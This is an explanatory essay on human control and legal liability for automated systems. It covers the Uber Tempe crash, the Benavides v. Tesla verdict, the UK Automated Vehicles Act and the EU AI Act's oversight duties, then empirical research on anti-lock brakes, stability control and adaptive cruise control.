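People give two reasons for letting a person overrule a machine. The first is that it produces better results. Experiments can test this, and the answer can change as machines improve. The second is that some decisions belong to particular people, even if a machine would make them more accurately. A patient, for example, may refuse an operation even if a computer correctly predicts that it would help.

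Evidence that overrides reduce accuracy therefore counts against the first reason but does not refute the second. Still, if a human veto on a weapon or a medical decision leads to more mistakes, those who want to keep it should be able to explain why the authority is worth the extra mistakes.

The second reason is also much stronger in some cases than in others. A patient has a special claim to decide about their own body. Drivers have no right to hit a pedestrian, so whether they should be able to cancel emergency braking depends mostly on results, including how often the system brakes for no reason. For weapons, the claim rests on the commander's accountability for the attack. But a commander who has half a second to object, or no way of checking the target, has only formal authority. Anyone who defends the veto on grounds of legitimacy must therefore also make sure that the commander can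 use it.

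## Who answers in law when an automated system causes harm

A person with formal authority over a machine but little real control over it can still end up in court when the machine hurts someone. Some of the clearest examples come from automated driving, where courts have had to decide whether the person in the driver's seat or the company that built the system was responsible.

### A test car in Tempe

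On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
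| --- | --- |
| About 6 | The operator looks down. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. |
| 1.5 | It detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it. |
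| 1.2 | It predicts that a bicycle will be fully in the car's path. Steering round is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and an alarm sounds. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

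Uber's engineers added a one-second delay before emergency braking because the company worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If the strongest braking the software could use would still not prevent a crash, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

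Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving, because the two radars might have interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency instead. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

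The operator probably could have stopped the car in time. At 44 mph, a car braking as hard as Tempe police thought possible on that road needs about 22 metres to stop, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers another 30. An operator who noticed the danger 2.6 seconds before impact would therefore have had barely enough time to stop. Herzberg had been in clear view for three seconds by then, and the NTSB also found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it.

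The board named her distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. The company had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit that tested the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

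Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention is a good reason for Uber not to have relied on one person to keep watch on a route its cars had driven about 50,000 times. It doesn't excuse the operator, because the show was already streaming before the car reached a public road.

Only the operator faced prosecution. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

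The safety operator could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over. But Uber had months in which it could have prevented the death in several ways, such as by keeping the second operator. The criminal case considered control during the last six seconds but not the control Uber had before the trip began.

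### Dividing the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a partial driving automation system that the driver must constantly supervise. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph into a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

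In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts the full compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33 per cent share came to $19.5 million and $23.1 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

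The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had three design defects:

- It worked on roads it was not designed for.
- It checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel and not with a camera.
- It braked automatically only for objects in the car's own lane.

They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. In a motion asking the judge to set the verdict aside, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

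Both McGee and Tesla had some control over the risk. McGee could watch the road and brake, while Tesla chose where Autopilot would switch on and how it checked that the driver was attending. It is harder to say whether better choices by Tesla would have changed the outcome. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, McGee might have reached for the phone anyway, or he might have left it on the floor because he was steering the car himself. Tesla called the expert evidence on this question speculative. But nobody can observe what a driver would have done in a different car, so a jury has to make some judgement of this kind whenever a design may have encouraged inattention.

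Tesla's supporters also say that the verdict holds a 2019 car to later standards. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the missing features were not customary at the time, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there. The worry about false braking is reasonable, and Uber's engineers had it too. The argument from custom is weaker for the other two features, which were a restriction to mapped motorways and a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Cadillac had been selling a car with both in its hands-free system since 2017.

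Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla argues that the limit should be based on its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

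The amount a manufacturer pays also depends on who is hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who is 67 per cent at fault recovers nothing. If McGee had been the one injured, Tesla could have paid him nothing, even with the same control over the design and the same third of the fault.

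### The user-in-charge in Britain

Under the British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the driver's legal position depends on whether anyone has to watch the road. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to step in. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains that each authorisation must specify how the self-driving feature switches on and off, and where and in what circumstances it works. A company must also take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and commits an offence if it withholds important safety information.

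While the feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take control but isn't controlling the car. *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), Part 2 of the Act, gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences arising from the way the car drives itself. If the car jumps a red light, the company answers to the regulator. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so the user must still be sober and hold a licence. The user also keeps duties unrelated to how the car drives, such as insuring it.

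The car can issue a transition demand for the user to take over, which starts a transition period. The user's immunity ends when that period ends, even if the user has not taken control. The car must keep driving safely during the period and must be able to cope if the user does not respond.

The Act requires the transition period to be long enough for the user to get ready and take control, but does not specify how many seconds that is. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins its own emergency stop. The Act's fairness depends largely on the length of the transition period, given how distracted drivers performed in takeover experiments.

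Part 2 also covers dangers the car created before the user took over, like the one MCAS created for the Ethiopian 737 MAX pilots. A user who takes over just before an unavoidable crash keeps the immunity unless their driving after taking over falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributes to the offence.

The immunity is from criminal prosecution, and compensation is handled separately. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), a 2018 Act has insurers pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This means victims don't have to wait for a court to decide whether the driver or the software was at fault.

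The Act would not have protected McGee or the operator in Tempe. Both were supposed to monitor the road, so neither would have counted as a user-in-charge. Drivers who supervise partial automation remain fully liable in Britain, despite the limits of human vigilance. The Act does help them by making it an offence to market a partially automated car in terms likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

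The immunity was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024. Part 5, on permits for automated passenger services such as robotaxis, came into force on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*, 2026). The government said in 2025 that it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

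The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of machines. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Cars are largely outside these rules because the EU approves them under separate legislation.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing this must be able to:

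- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

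Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation using the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank would break this rule if it put a junior clerk in charge of checking a credit-scoring system but let only a senior manager reverse the system's decisions. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious enough risk.

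Together, the two articles come close to requiring that authority and ability match responsibility. They cover information, means and permission, but neither explicitly mentions time. A recruiter may have the training to question a ranking of job applicants and the authority to change it, but have only 20 seconds for each applicant. A regulator could argue that this is inadequate support or ineffective oversight, but the deployer could reply that the Act sets no minimum time.

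Awareness of over-reliance may also do little good. The weaker inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiment relied too little on a good machine, so such awareness would not have helped them.

The EU's AI Act places the duties of human oversight on the provider and the deployer, and a company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act imposes no fine on the employee who oversees the system, though an employer might still discipline that employee after a mistake. It doesn't provide compensation for victims, who have to rely on other laws such as the EU's revised product liability directive. The directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

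Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation postponing them came into force on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

### Who could have prevented the harm

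The cases and statutes differ in how closely legal responsibility follows the power to prevent harm:

| Case or rule | Who answers | Could they prevent the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe prosecution | The operator | Yes, by watching the road, but so could Uber, which faced no charge |
| Benavides verdict | McGee and Tesla | McGee could; whether Tesla could is part of the appeal |
| UK Act, while the car drives itself | The company responsible for the car | Yes, through design and updates |
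| UK Act, after the transition period | The user | Only if the user noticed the demand and had time to act on it |
| EU AI Act | The provider and the deployer | The provider can change the system; the deployer can choose, staff and suspend it |

The two statutes match responsibility to control more closely than the American cases do. Legislators can assign duties before anyone is hurt, including to companies that make their decisions months in advance, while a prosecutor starts with a death and a particular person's conduct. But the British immunity and the European duties have not yet been tested in practice, and the hardest British cases will probably involve users who missed a transition demand.

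### When liability doesn't follow control

Legal responsibility may serve a purpose, such as compensation, even when the person who bears it has little control. An injured pedestrian needs money whether the driver, the software or bad luck caused the crash, and the driver is easy to find and normally has insurance. This is a good argument for making someone pay promptly, but the payer need not be the person supervising the machine, and in Britain, for example, it is the insurer.

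Deterrence is the other purpose, and it depends on what the person can change. Both McGee and the Tempe operator could have left their phones alone, and the threat of liability gives other drivers a reason to do so. But that threat can't make people concentrate for hours on a road where nothing happens. Deployers have more options, even when they don't understand the model they use. A hospital can't correct a diagnostic program's errors itself, but it can test the program before buying it, insist that the supplier pay for mistakes, or choose another product. Holding the hospital liable might therefore make patients safer.

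In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that liability can also deter safety improvements, because manufacturers will drop new safety features if each one exposes them to huge damages when a reckless driver misuses it. That could happen, particularly if punitive awards are unpredictable. But a manufacturer can also reduce its exposure by limiting where a feature works or checking the driver's attention better, as the plaintiffs in Benavides wanted Tesla to do. The brief does not measure which response is more common.

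Punishing a supervisor who could not have prevented the harm does little for either compensation or deterrence. Probation or prison doesn't compensate the victim, and the supervisor can't insure against either. The threat of punishment might deter some people from accepting such jobs, but those who need the work will take them anyway, so the company will still have a supervisor.

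## Anti-lock brakes: a narrow task handed over completely

An anti-lock braking system (ABS) takes over one small part of driving, and the driver doesn't have to supervise it. This makes it a simpler case than the cars in Tempe and Key Largo, where a person was supposed to watch a machine that did most of the driving. A driver with ABS still decides when to brake and where to steer, but when a wheel is about to stop turning, the system alone controls how hard the brake presses on it.

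### How the system works

Drivers steer by turning the front wheels, which works only while those wheels are rolling. If a driver brakes so hard that the front wheels lock, the tyres slide. Friction then opposes the slide whichever way the wheels point, so the car keeps going straight even if the driver turns the steering wheel. If the rear wheels lock, the car can spin.

Engineers measure how close a wheel is to locking by its slip:

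slip = (car speed − wheel surface speed) / car speed

The wheel surface speed is how fast the tread moves around the wheel. If the car travels at 25 metres per second and the tread moves at 20, the slip is 5/25, or 20 per cent. A freely rolling wheel has zero slip and a locked wheel has 100 per cent. On most hard surfaces a tyre brakes best at a fairly low slip, often between 10 and 20 per cent, and its sideways grip weakens as the slip increases. The driver therefore needs to brake hard without locking the wheels, which few people can do in an emergency.

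ABS monitors the speed of the wheels. When one is about to lock, the system releases the brake on that wheel, lets it roll again, and reapplies the pressure. This cycle repeats many times a second, according to *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), an evaluation for the US road safety regulator NHTSA. Even a very skilled driver could not brake each wheel separately, because one pedal controls all four brakes.

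The driver cannot overrule ABS by pressing the pedal harder. Easing off ends its intervention but also reduces braking force. This division of control satisfies the rule that authority should not exceed ability, since the machine has sole authority over something only it can do well. Deciding who should have final authority is harder for systems that can take more control from the driver.

ABS also changes the driver's task. Driving instructors used to teach people to pump the brake pedal on slippery roads, which is a slow version of what ABS does. With ABS, pumping interrupts the system, so the driver has to keep pressing firmly, even though the pedal may vibrate and the brakes may make an alarming noise. The driver can also steer during an emergency stop, which was often impossible before.

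### What engineers expected

ABS did very well on the test track. Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 12 cars and two light trucks with the system switched on and off. In 494 straight-line emergency stops with ABS on, no vehicle turned sideways at all. With ABS off, vehicles did so in 72 of 88 stops on wet road sealant, a very slippery surface. The typical effect on stopping distance depended on the surface:

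| Surface | Change in stopping distance with ABS |
| --- | --- |
| Dry concrete | 5% shorter |
| Wet asphalt or concrete | 14% shorter |
| Wet road sealant | 43% shorter |
| Gravel | 28% longer |

ABS does worse on gravel because locked wheels push up a heap of stones that helps to stop the car.

A German researcher predicted in 1986 that fitting ABS to every car would reduce serious accidents by 10 to 15 per cent. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that such forecasts assumed people would drive at the same speeds and distances as before. The test drivers were also experts who knew to brake firmly and steer gently.

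### Do drivers take more risks?

Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people act after someone adds a safety or assistance system. A simple formula expresses how much of the expected benefit remains:

actual benefit = expected benefit × (1 + f)

If engineers expect 12 per cent fewer accidents and get 6 per cent fewer, f is −0.5. At −1 the benefit disappears, and below −1 the new system increases accidents. But f measures only the size of the shortfall, so it would be the same whether drivers took more risks or used the brakes incorrectly.

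The strongest claim about adaptation is risk homeostasis theory. Wilde (2011), in *Accident Models: Risk Homeostasis*, argues that people have a target level of risk, which they accept in return for benefits such as arriving sooner. When drivers feel safer than their target, they drive less cautiously until the risk they perceive matches it again. On this theory, accidents per hour of driving should return to their old level in the long run, so f should be −1. Wilde would therefore try to lower the target, for example by rewarding people for avoiding accidents. Wilde's *Safety Incentive Programmes* describes a German scheme that paid professional drivers 350 marks for each half-year without an accident that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell by more than two-thirds in the first year. This shows that rewards can work, but it doesn't rule out better brakes also reducing accidents.

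Researchers in Munich tested the theory by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment is a major strength because cautious people might otherwise choose ABS more often, or people who drive a lot might buy the expensive cars that have it.

The two groups had about the same crash rate, as the theory predicts, but different kinds of crashes. Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, reviews the trial in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998). He thinks ABS probably reduced the total harm, because the crashes it seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented. The Munich researchers identified six ways in which drivers might use up the benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer.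 But they studied behaviour at least a year after the accident data ended, so the trial isn't evidence that these changes caused particular crashes.

Another taxi study, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), found that taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front more closely than taxis without it. The study combined video recordings of 213 taxis heading for Oslo airport with questionnaires that the drivers completed on arrival. Taxis with ABS did not go faster, though heavy traffic may have stopped drivers from choosing their own speed. Drivers were not randomly assigned to taxis with or without ABS, so those who like to follow closely may have been more likely to have it.

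Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) looked for adaptation to ABS among ordinary drivers in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*. They measured the speed of passing cars at four sites in Ohio and used licence plates to find out which had ABS. The differences in speed between cars with and without ABS were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that ABS was not causing adaptation in real driving. That conclusion seems too strong, since they measured only speed and cars with ABS tended to be faster at every site.

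Their next study was more thorough. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent people instrumented cars for two months, one with ABS and one without. They found no significant difference between the two in speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or lane changes. Each driver used both kinds of brakes, so differences between drivers can't explain the result. The measurements could probably detect at least some changes in driving, since they did show the expected differences between age groups.

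Mazzae and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier track experiment in which people with ABS drove faster and braked later. But those people had also heard about the benefits of ABS and practised using it, while the comparison group had ordinary brakes and no explanation. What the experimenters told them may therefore have affected their driving as much as the brakes did.

The Oslo and Ohio results may both be right. Taxi drivers spend all day on the road, so they have more chances to learn what ABS can do, and they may earn more by hurrying. An ordinary driver might go a month without braking hard enough to activate it. If so, professional drivers would adapt more than others, but neither study tested this directly.

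### What happened to crashes

NHTSA's first evaluation of ABS on cars compared the last model years without it to the first model years with it. The two groups of cars did not spend the same amount of time on the road, so a simple count of crashes would have been misleading. The evaluators therefore divided the number of crashes that ABS might affect by the number of crashes that it should barely affect. For fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993, the figures were:

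| Cars | Run-off-road crashes | Multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without ABS | 431 | 1,021 | 0.422 |
| With ABS | 463 | 858 | 0.540 |

Fatal run-off-road crashes, in which a car overturned or hit a fixed object such as a tree, increased by 28 per cent with ABS. Fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads fell by 24 per cent, so ABS seemed to replace one kind of fatal crash with another. NHTSA called the increase surprising and was not certain that ABS had caused it.

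In 1995 the regulator, carmakers and insurers began teaching drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". Three studies published between 2000 and 2002 no longer found a significant increase in run-off-road crashes of cars, and many safety experts concluded that the problem had largely gone away. But those studies used only two or three years of data, so they could easily have missed a smaller increase. Kahane and Dang analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007 and found that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared. Their main results for cars, with 90 per cent confidence intervals, were:

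| Type of crash | Change with ABS | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All fatal crashes | −1% | −4% to +2% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | +9% | +3% to +15% |
| The same, on wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% | +20% to +50% |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% | −20% to −5% |
| All crashes, fatal or not | −6% | −8% to −4% |
| At-fault collisions with other vehicles, fatal or not | −17% | −22% to −13% |

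ABS therefore had almost no net effect on fatal crashes but prevented many less serious ones. Results for light trucks and vans were similar, with a 1 per cent increase in fatal crashes, well within the margin of error, and an 8 per cent reduction in all crashes.

The drop in crashes counts against the strict form of risk homeostasis theory, which predicts no lasting improvement. Kahane and Dang also found that crashes causing non-fatal injuries fell by about as much as crashes overall, so the benefit was not limited to crashes that only damaged vehicles. Wilde could reply that they did not measure accidents per hour of driving, the rate the theory concerns. For the theory to hold, though, drivers would have had to adapt in a way that the comparison missed.

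ABS can also shift risk to other drivers. Evans compared seven General Motors models from 1991, when none had ABS, and 1992, when all did. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32 per cent less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, with standard errors of 8 and 14 percentage points. A likely reason is that a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room. The extra rear impacts could make ABS look slightly too good in Kahane and Dang's analysis of fatal crashes, because they counted cars hit from behind among the crashes that ABS should barely affect.

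### Who benefited, and what they knew

Crash records show little about what drivers understood, so Broughton and Baughan (2000), in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, asked British car owners directly. They sent out 80,000 questionnaires and received about 21,000 usable replies, which described 1,684 accidents in the previous year. Drivers with ABS reported about 10 per cent fewer accidents per year. After the researchers adjusted for differences in drivers, mileage and cars, the reduction was only 3 per cent, and it varied between groups:

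| Drivers | Change in accidents with ABS | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men up to 55 | −16% | −28% to −1% |
| Men over 55 | +10% | −11% to +36% |
| Women | +18% | −1% to +40% |
| Everyone | −3% | −12% to +7% |

Only the result for younger men is statistically significant. The researchers split the men at 55 after early results suggested that the effect differed by age, which makes the contrast look more certain than it is. Only about a quarter of the owners replied, so drivers who had embarrassing accidents may be missing.

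Among surveyed drivers who had ABS, only 49 per cent of men and 34 per cent of women knew to keep their foot hard on the brake in an emergency. But those who knew this did not clearly have fewer accidents. This may be because people stamp on the pedal in a real emergency regardless of how they would answer a questionnaire.

Knowing that ABS lets drivers steer while braking seemed to matter more. Men with ABS who got all four questions about this wrong had 32 per cent more accidents than men without ABS, while those who got at least three right had 17 per cent fewer. Among women, the difference ranged from 26 per cent more to 2 per cent fewer, but neither figure was statistically significant.

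Careful drivers might simply know more about their cars, so Broughton and Baughan also looked at drivers without ABS. For them, knowing about steering made almost no difference. Knowing how ABS affects stopping distances went with fewer accidents whether or not the car had ABS, so that knowledge may just be a sign of a careful driver. The comparison makes the steering result more convincing, but the result is still uncertain because, for men with ABS, each additional correct answer went with 8 per cent fewer accidents, with an interval from 17 per cent fewer to 2 per cent more.

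### Why more cars left the road

Kahane and Dang found no convincing explanation for the increase in run-off-road crashes. Other changes to the models with ABS, such as more powerful engines, might have caused it. But on wet, snowy or icy roads the increase appeared in four separate groups of cars, including models that later dropped ABS as standard equipment. That makes a coincidence unlikely and leaves three main explanations.

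Drivers may adapt to ABS by taking more risks, which could explain why some crashes increased while others fell. A driver who speeds up because of ABS might still stop in time behind another car but take a bend too fast, where ABS does not help. The Oslo study and the track experiment partly support this explanation, but the month-by-month comparison in Ohio found no such change in driving.

A study by Harless and Hoffer, which Kahane and Dang summarise, also casts doubt on adaptation as an explanation for the early increase. From 1993 to 1995, drivers who had been drinking had 64 per cent more fatal crashes than expected in cars with ABS, while sober drivers had 11 per cent fewer. The excess among drinking drivers disappeared in the next three years. If they had crashed because ABS made them feel safe, the excess should have continued as they got used to the system. Harless and Hoffer suggest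 instead that drinking drivers were slower to learn how to use it.

Drivers who pump the pedal, or let go when it vibrates, lose some of the benefit of anti-lock brakes. In one of the first accidents involving ABS, according to Issues in Science and Technology, a police officer in a high-speed chase felt the unfamiliar vibration and took his foot off the brake. The increase in run-off-road crashes fell from 28 to 9 per cent after drivers had received better information and gained more experience.

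But incorrect braking does not easily explain the rest of the increase. If drivers were releasing the brake, they should also have hit the car ahead more often, but those collisions became less common. The British survey also found no clear benefit from knowing how to use the pedal.

ABS can make a car respond to steering in a way the driver isn't used to. A frightened driver may brake hard and jerk the steering wheel at the same time. If the front wheels lock, the car goes mostly straight ahead, but with ABS it still turns, and may leave the road. NHTSA tested this idea in a driving simulator and on wet and dry tracks. Mazzae and colleagues report that drivers did sometimes steer too much, but few left the road as a result.

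Kahane and Dang suggest that even moderate steering might start a spin during hard braking on a wet road, because the braking uses most of the tyres' grip. This would explain why run-off-road crashes rose much more on slippery roads. It would also explain why fatal crashes in which a car hit a fixed object side-on rose by 30 per cent overall and by 85 per cent on slippery roads, since a car that hits a tree sideways has usually been turning or spinning first.

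Incorrect use seems to best explain why the problem was worst in the early years, and spinning seems to best explain where it remained. Neither explanation is certain, because nobody measured what the drivers in the fatal crashes did with the brakes or the steering wheel. Adaptation may have added to the problem, particularly among drivers who knew the system well.

### Adding stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) deals with spins more directly. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is moving, and if the car starts to skid, it brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power. Unlike ABS, it can act when the driver is not braking. The driver still chooses the direction, and ESC helps keep the car on that path.

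An earlier NHTSA evaluation found that adding ESC to cars that already had ABS reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 per cent. Kahane and Dang combined this with their own 9 per cent increase for ABS:

1 − (1.09 × 0.64) = 0.30

A car with both systems should therefore have about 30 per cent fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than a car with neither. For all fatal crashes, the combined reduction is 15 per cent for cars and 27 per cent for light trucks and vans. These estimates are based on early ESC data, and they don't prove that ABS had been causing spins, because ESC prevents many skids unrelated to braking.

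### Trust in a system that rarely acts

Most of these studies did not measure trust. The Oslo researchers measured following distance, the Ohio researchers measured driving, and Broughton and Baughan measured knowledge. A driver who follows closely may trust the brakes, or may be in a hurry. The Munich researchers did study attitudes, and they suggested that drivers felt safer and overestimated ABS, which is closer to a finding about trust.

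The most direct evidence is NHTSA's 1998 national telephone survey, which Mazzae and colleagues summarise. Many drivers did not know what ABS did or even whether their car had it. Some evidence suggested that owners of cars with ABS had more confidence in it than other drivers did, although they misunderstood it in similar ways. Their trust was probably poorly calibrated, in Lee and See's terms, because people can hardly match their trust to a machine's abilities if they don't know what it does.

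Drivers also get few chances to correct a mistaken belief about ABS. In the British survey, only 30 per cent of drivers with ABS remembered noticing it work in a near miss. Most drivers in the American survey had learned about their brakes when they bought the car, so their trust may have depended more on the salesperson than on experience.

ABS spread quickly anyway. Carmakers began fitting modern four-wheel systems as standard on a few American-market models in 1985, and from 1994 at least 55 per cent of new cars sold in the United States had ABS. But sales are weak evidence of trust, because many buyers wanted the car for other reasons and ABS came with it. The share fell between 1999 and 2003, when several manufacturers made ABS optional. ABS became almost universal after the government required ESC, which includes ABS, on all new cars from September 2011.

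## Adaptive cruise control: a task divided by circumstances

Unlike anti-lock brakes, whose job the driver never has to take over, adaptive cruise control (ACC) does only part of the task of keeping a safe speed. How much it leaves to the driver depends on the traffic. The system follows the car ahead as long as moderate braking is enough. When it isn't, the driver has to notice and brake harder.

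### What the system does and what it leaves

The driver sets a cruising speed and a time gap, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a time gap of 1.8 seconds corresponds to 54 metres. A sensor, often a radar, measures the distance. ACC holds the chosen speed on a clear road and the chosen gap behind a slower car, and it switches between the two by itself.

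The current international standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), does not allow a time gap setting below 0.8 seconds and requires at least one between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. Some systems can follow a car to a standstill, while others work only above a minimum speed.

ACC also has a limit on how hard it may brake. The previous edition of the standard (ISO, 2010) set this limit at 3.5 m/s², averaged over two seconds. A driver in an emergency on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s². According to *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019), the ISO limit varies with speed, from 5 m/s² at low speed to 3.5 m/s² at high speed.

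The driver keeps full authority over the system. Under the 2010 edition, ACC switches off if the driver brakes harder than it does, and it releases the automatic brakes at once if the driver presses the accelerator further than it would. The driver also remains responsible for avoiding a crash. It is less certain that the driver can avoid one, because that depends on recognising which situations ACC won't handle.

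It can be difficult, even in principle, for a driver to know whether ACC will respond to a stopped car. The 2018 ISO standard does not require ACC to react to objects that are stationary or moving at less than a tenth of the car's own speed. If a system ignores stationary objects, the manufacturer only has to say so in the owner's manual. A draft of the next edition, on which ISO members were voting in 2026, keeps the exemption. ACC may therefore stop behind a car that slows to a stop while ACC is following it, but do nothing if the same car has already stopped when it comes into range, although the driver sees a stopped car in both cases.

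The dashboard may not show whether ACC has detected a car ahead, either. The 2010 edition required a display of whether ACC was on and what speed the driver had set, but it only recommended a signal for a detected car.

### How long the driver has

A simplified example shows how much time ACC's braking limit leaves the driver to take over. Two cars travel at 30 m/s, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 56.25 metres. ACC in the second car reacts instantly and brakes at 3.5 m/s². After t seconds the driver takes over and also brakes at 8 m/s².

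By then the second car has travelled 30t − 1.75t² metres and slowed to 30 − 3.5t. It needs another (30 − 3.5t)²/16 metres to stop. The driver only just avoids a crash if:

30t − 1.75t² + (30 − 3.5t)²/16 = gap + 56.25

With a gap of 54 metres, t is about 4.3 seconds, and with a gap of 30 metres it is about 2.0 seconds. This time has to cover everything the driver does before the brakes take effect, including looking up, understanding the situation and moving a foot to the pedal.

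| Gap | Time gap | Latest moment to brake if ACC brakes | Latest moment if ACC does nothing | Speed difference at impact if only ACC brakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.0 s | 59 km/h |
| 54 m | 1.8 s | 4.3 s | 1.8 s | 41 km/h |
| 66 m | 2.2 s | 6.0 s | 2.2 s | 24 km/h |

ACC at least doubles the driver's room to act here, so an attentive driver is safer with it than without it at the same distance. But none of these gaps is long enough for ACC to prevent the crash by itself, which would take about 72 metres, or 2.4 seconds.

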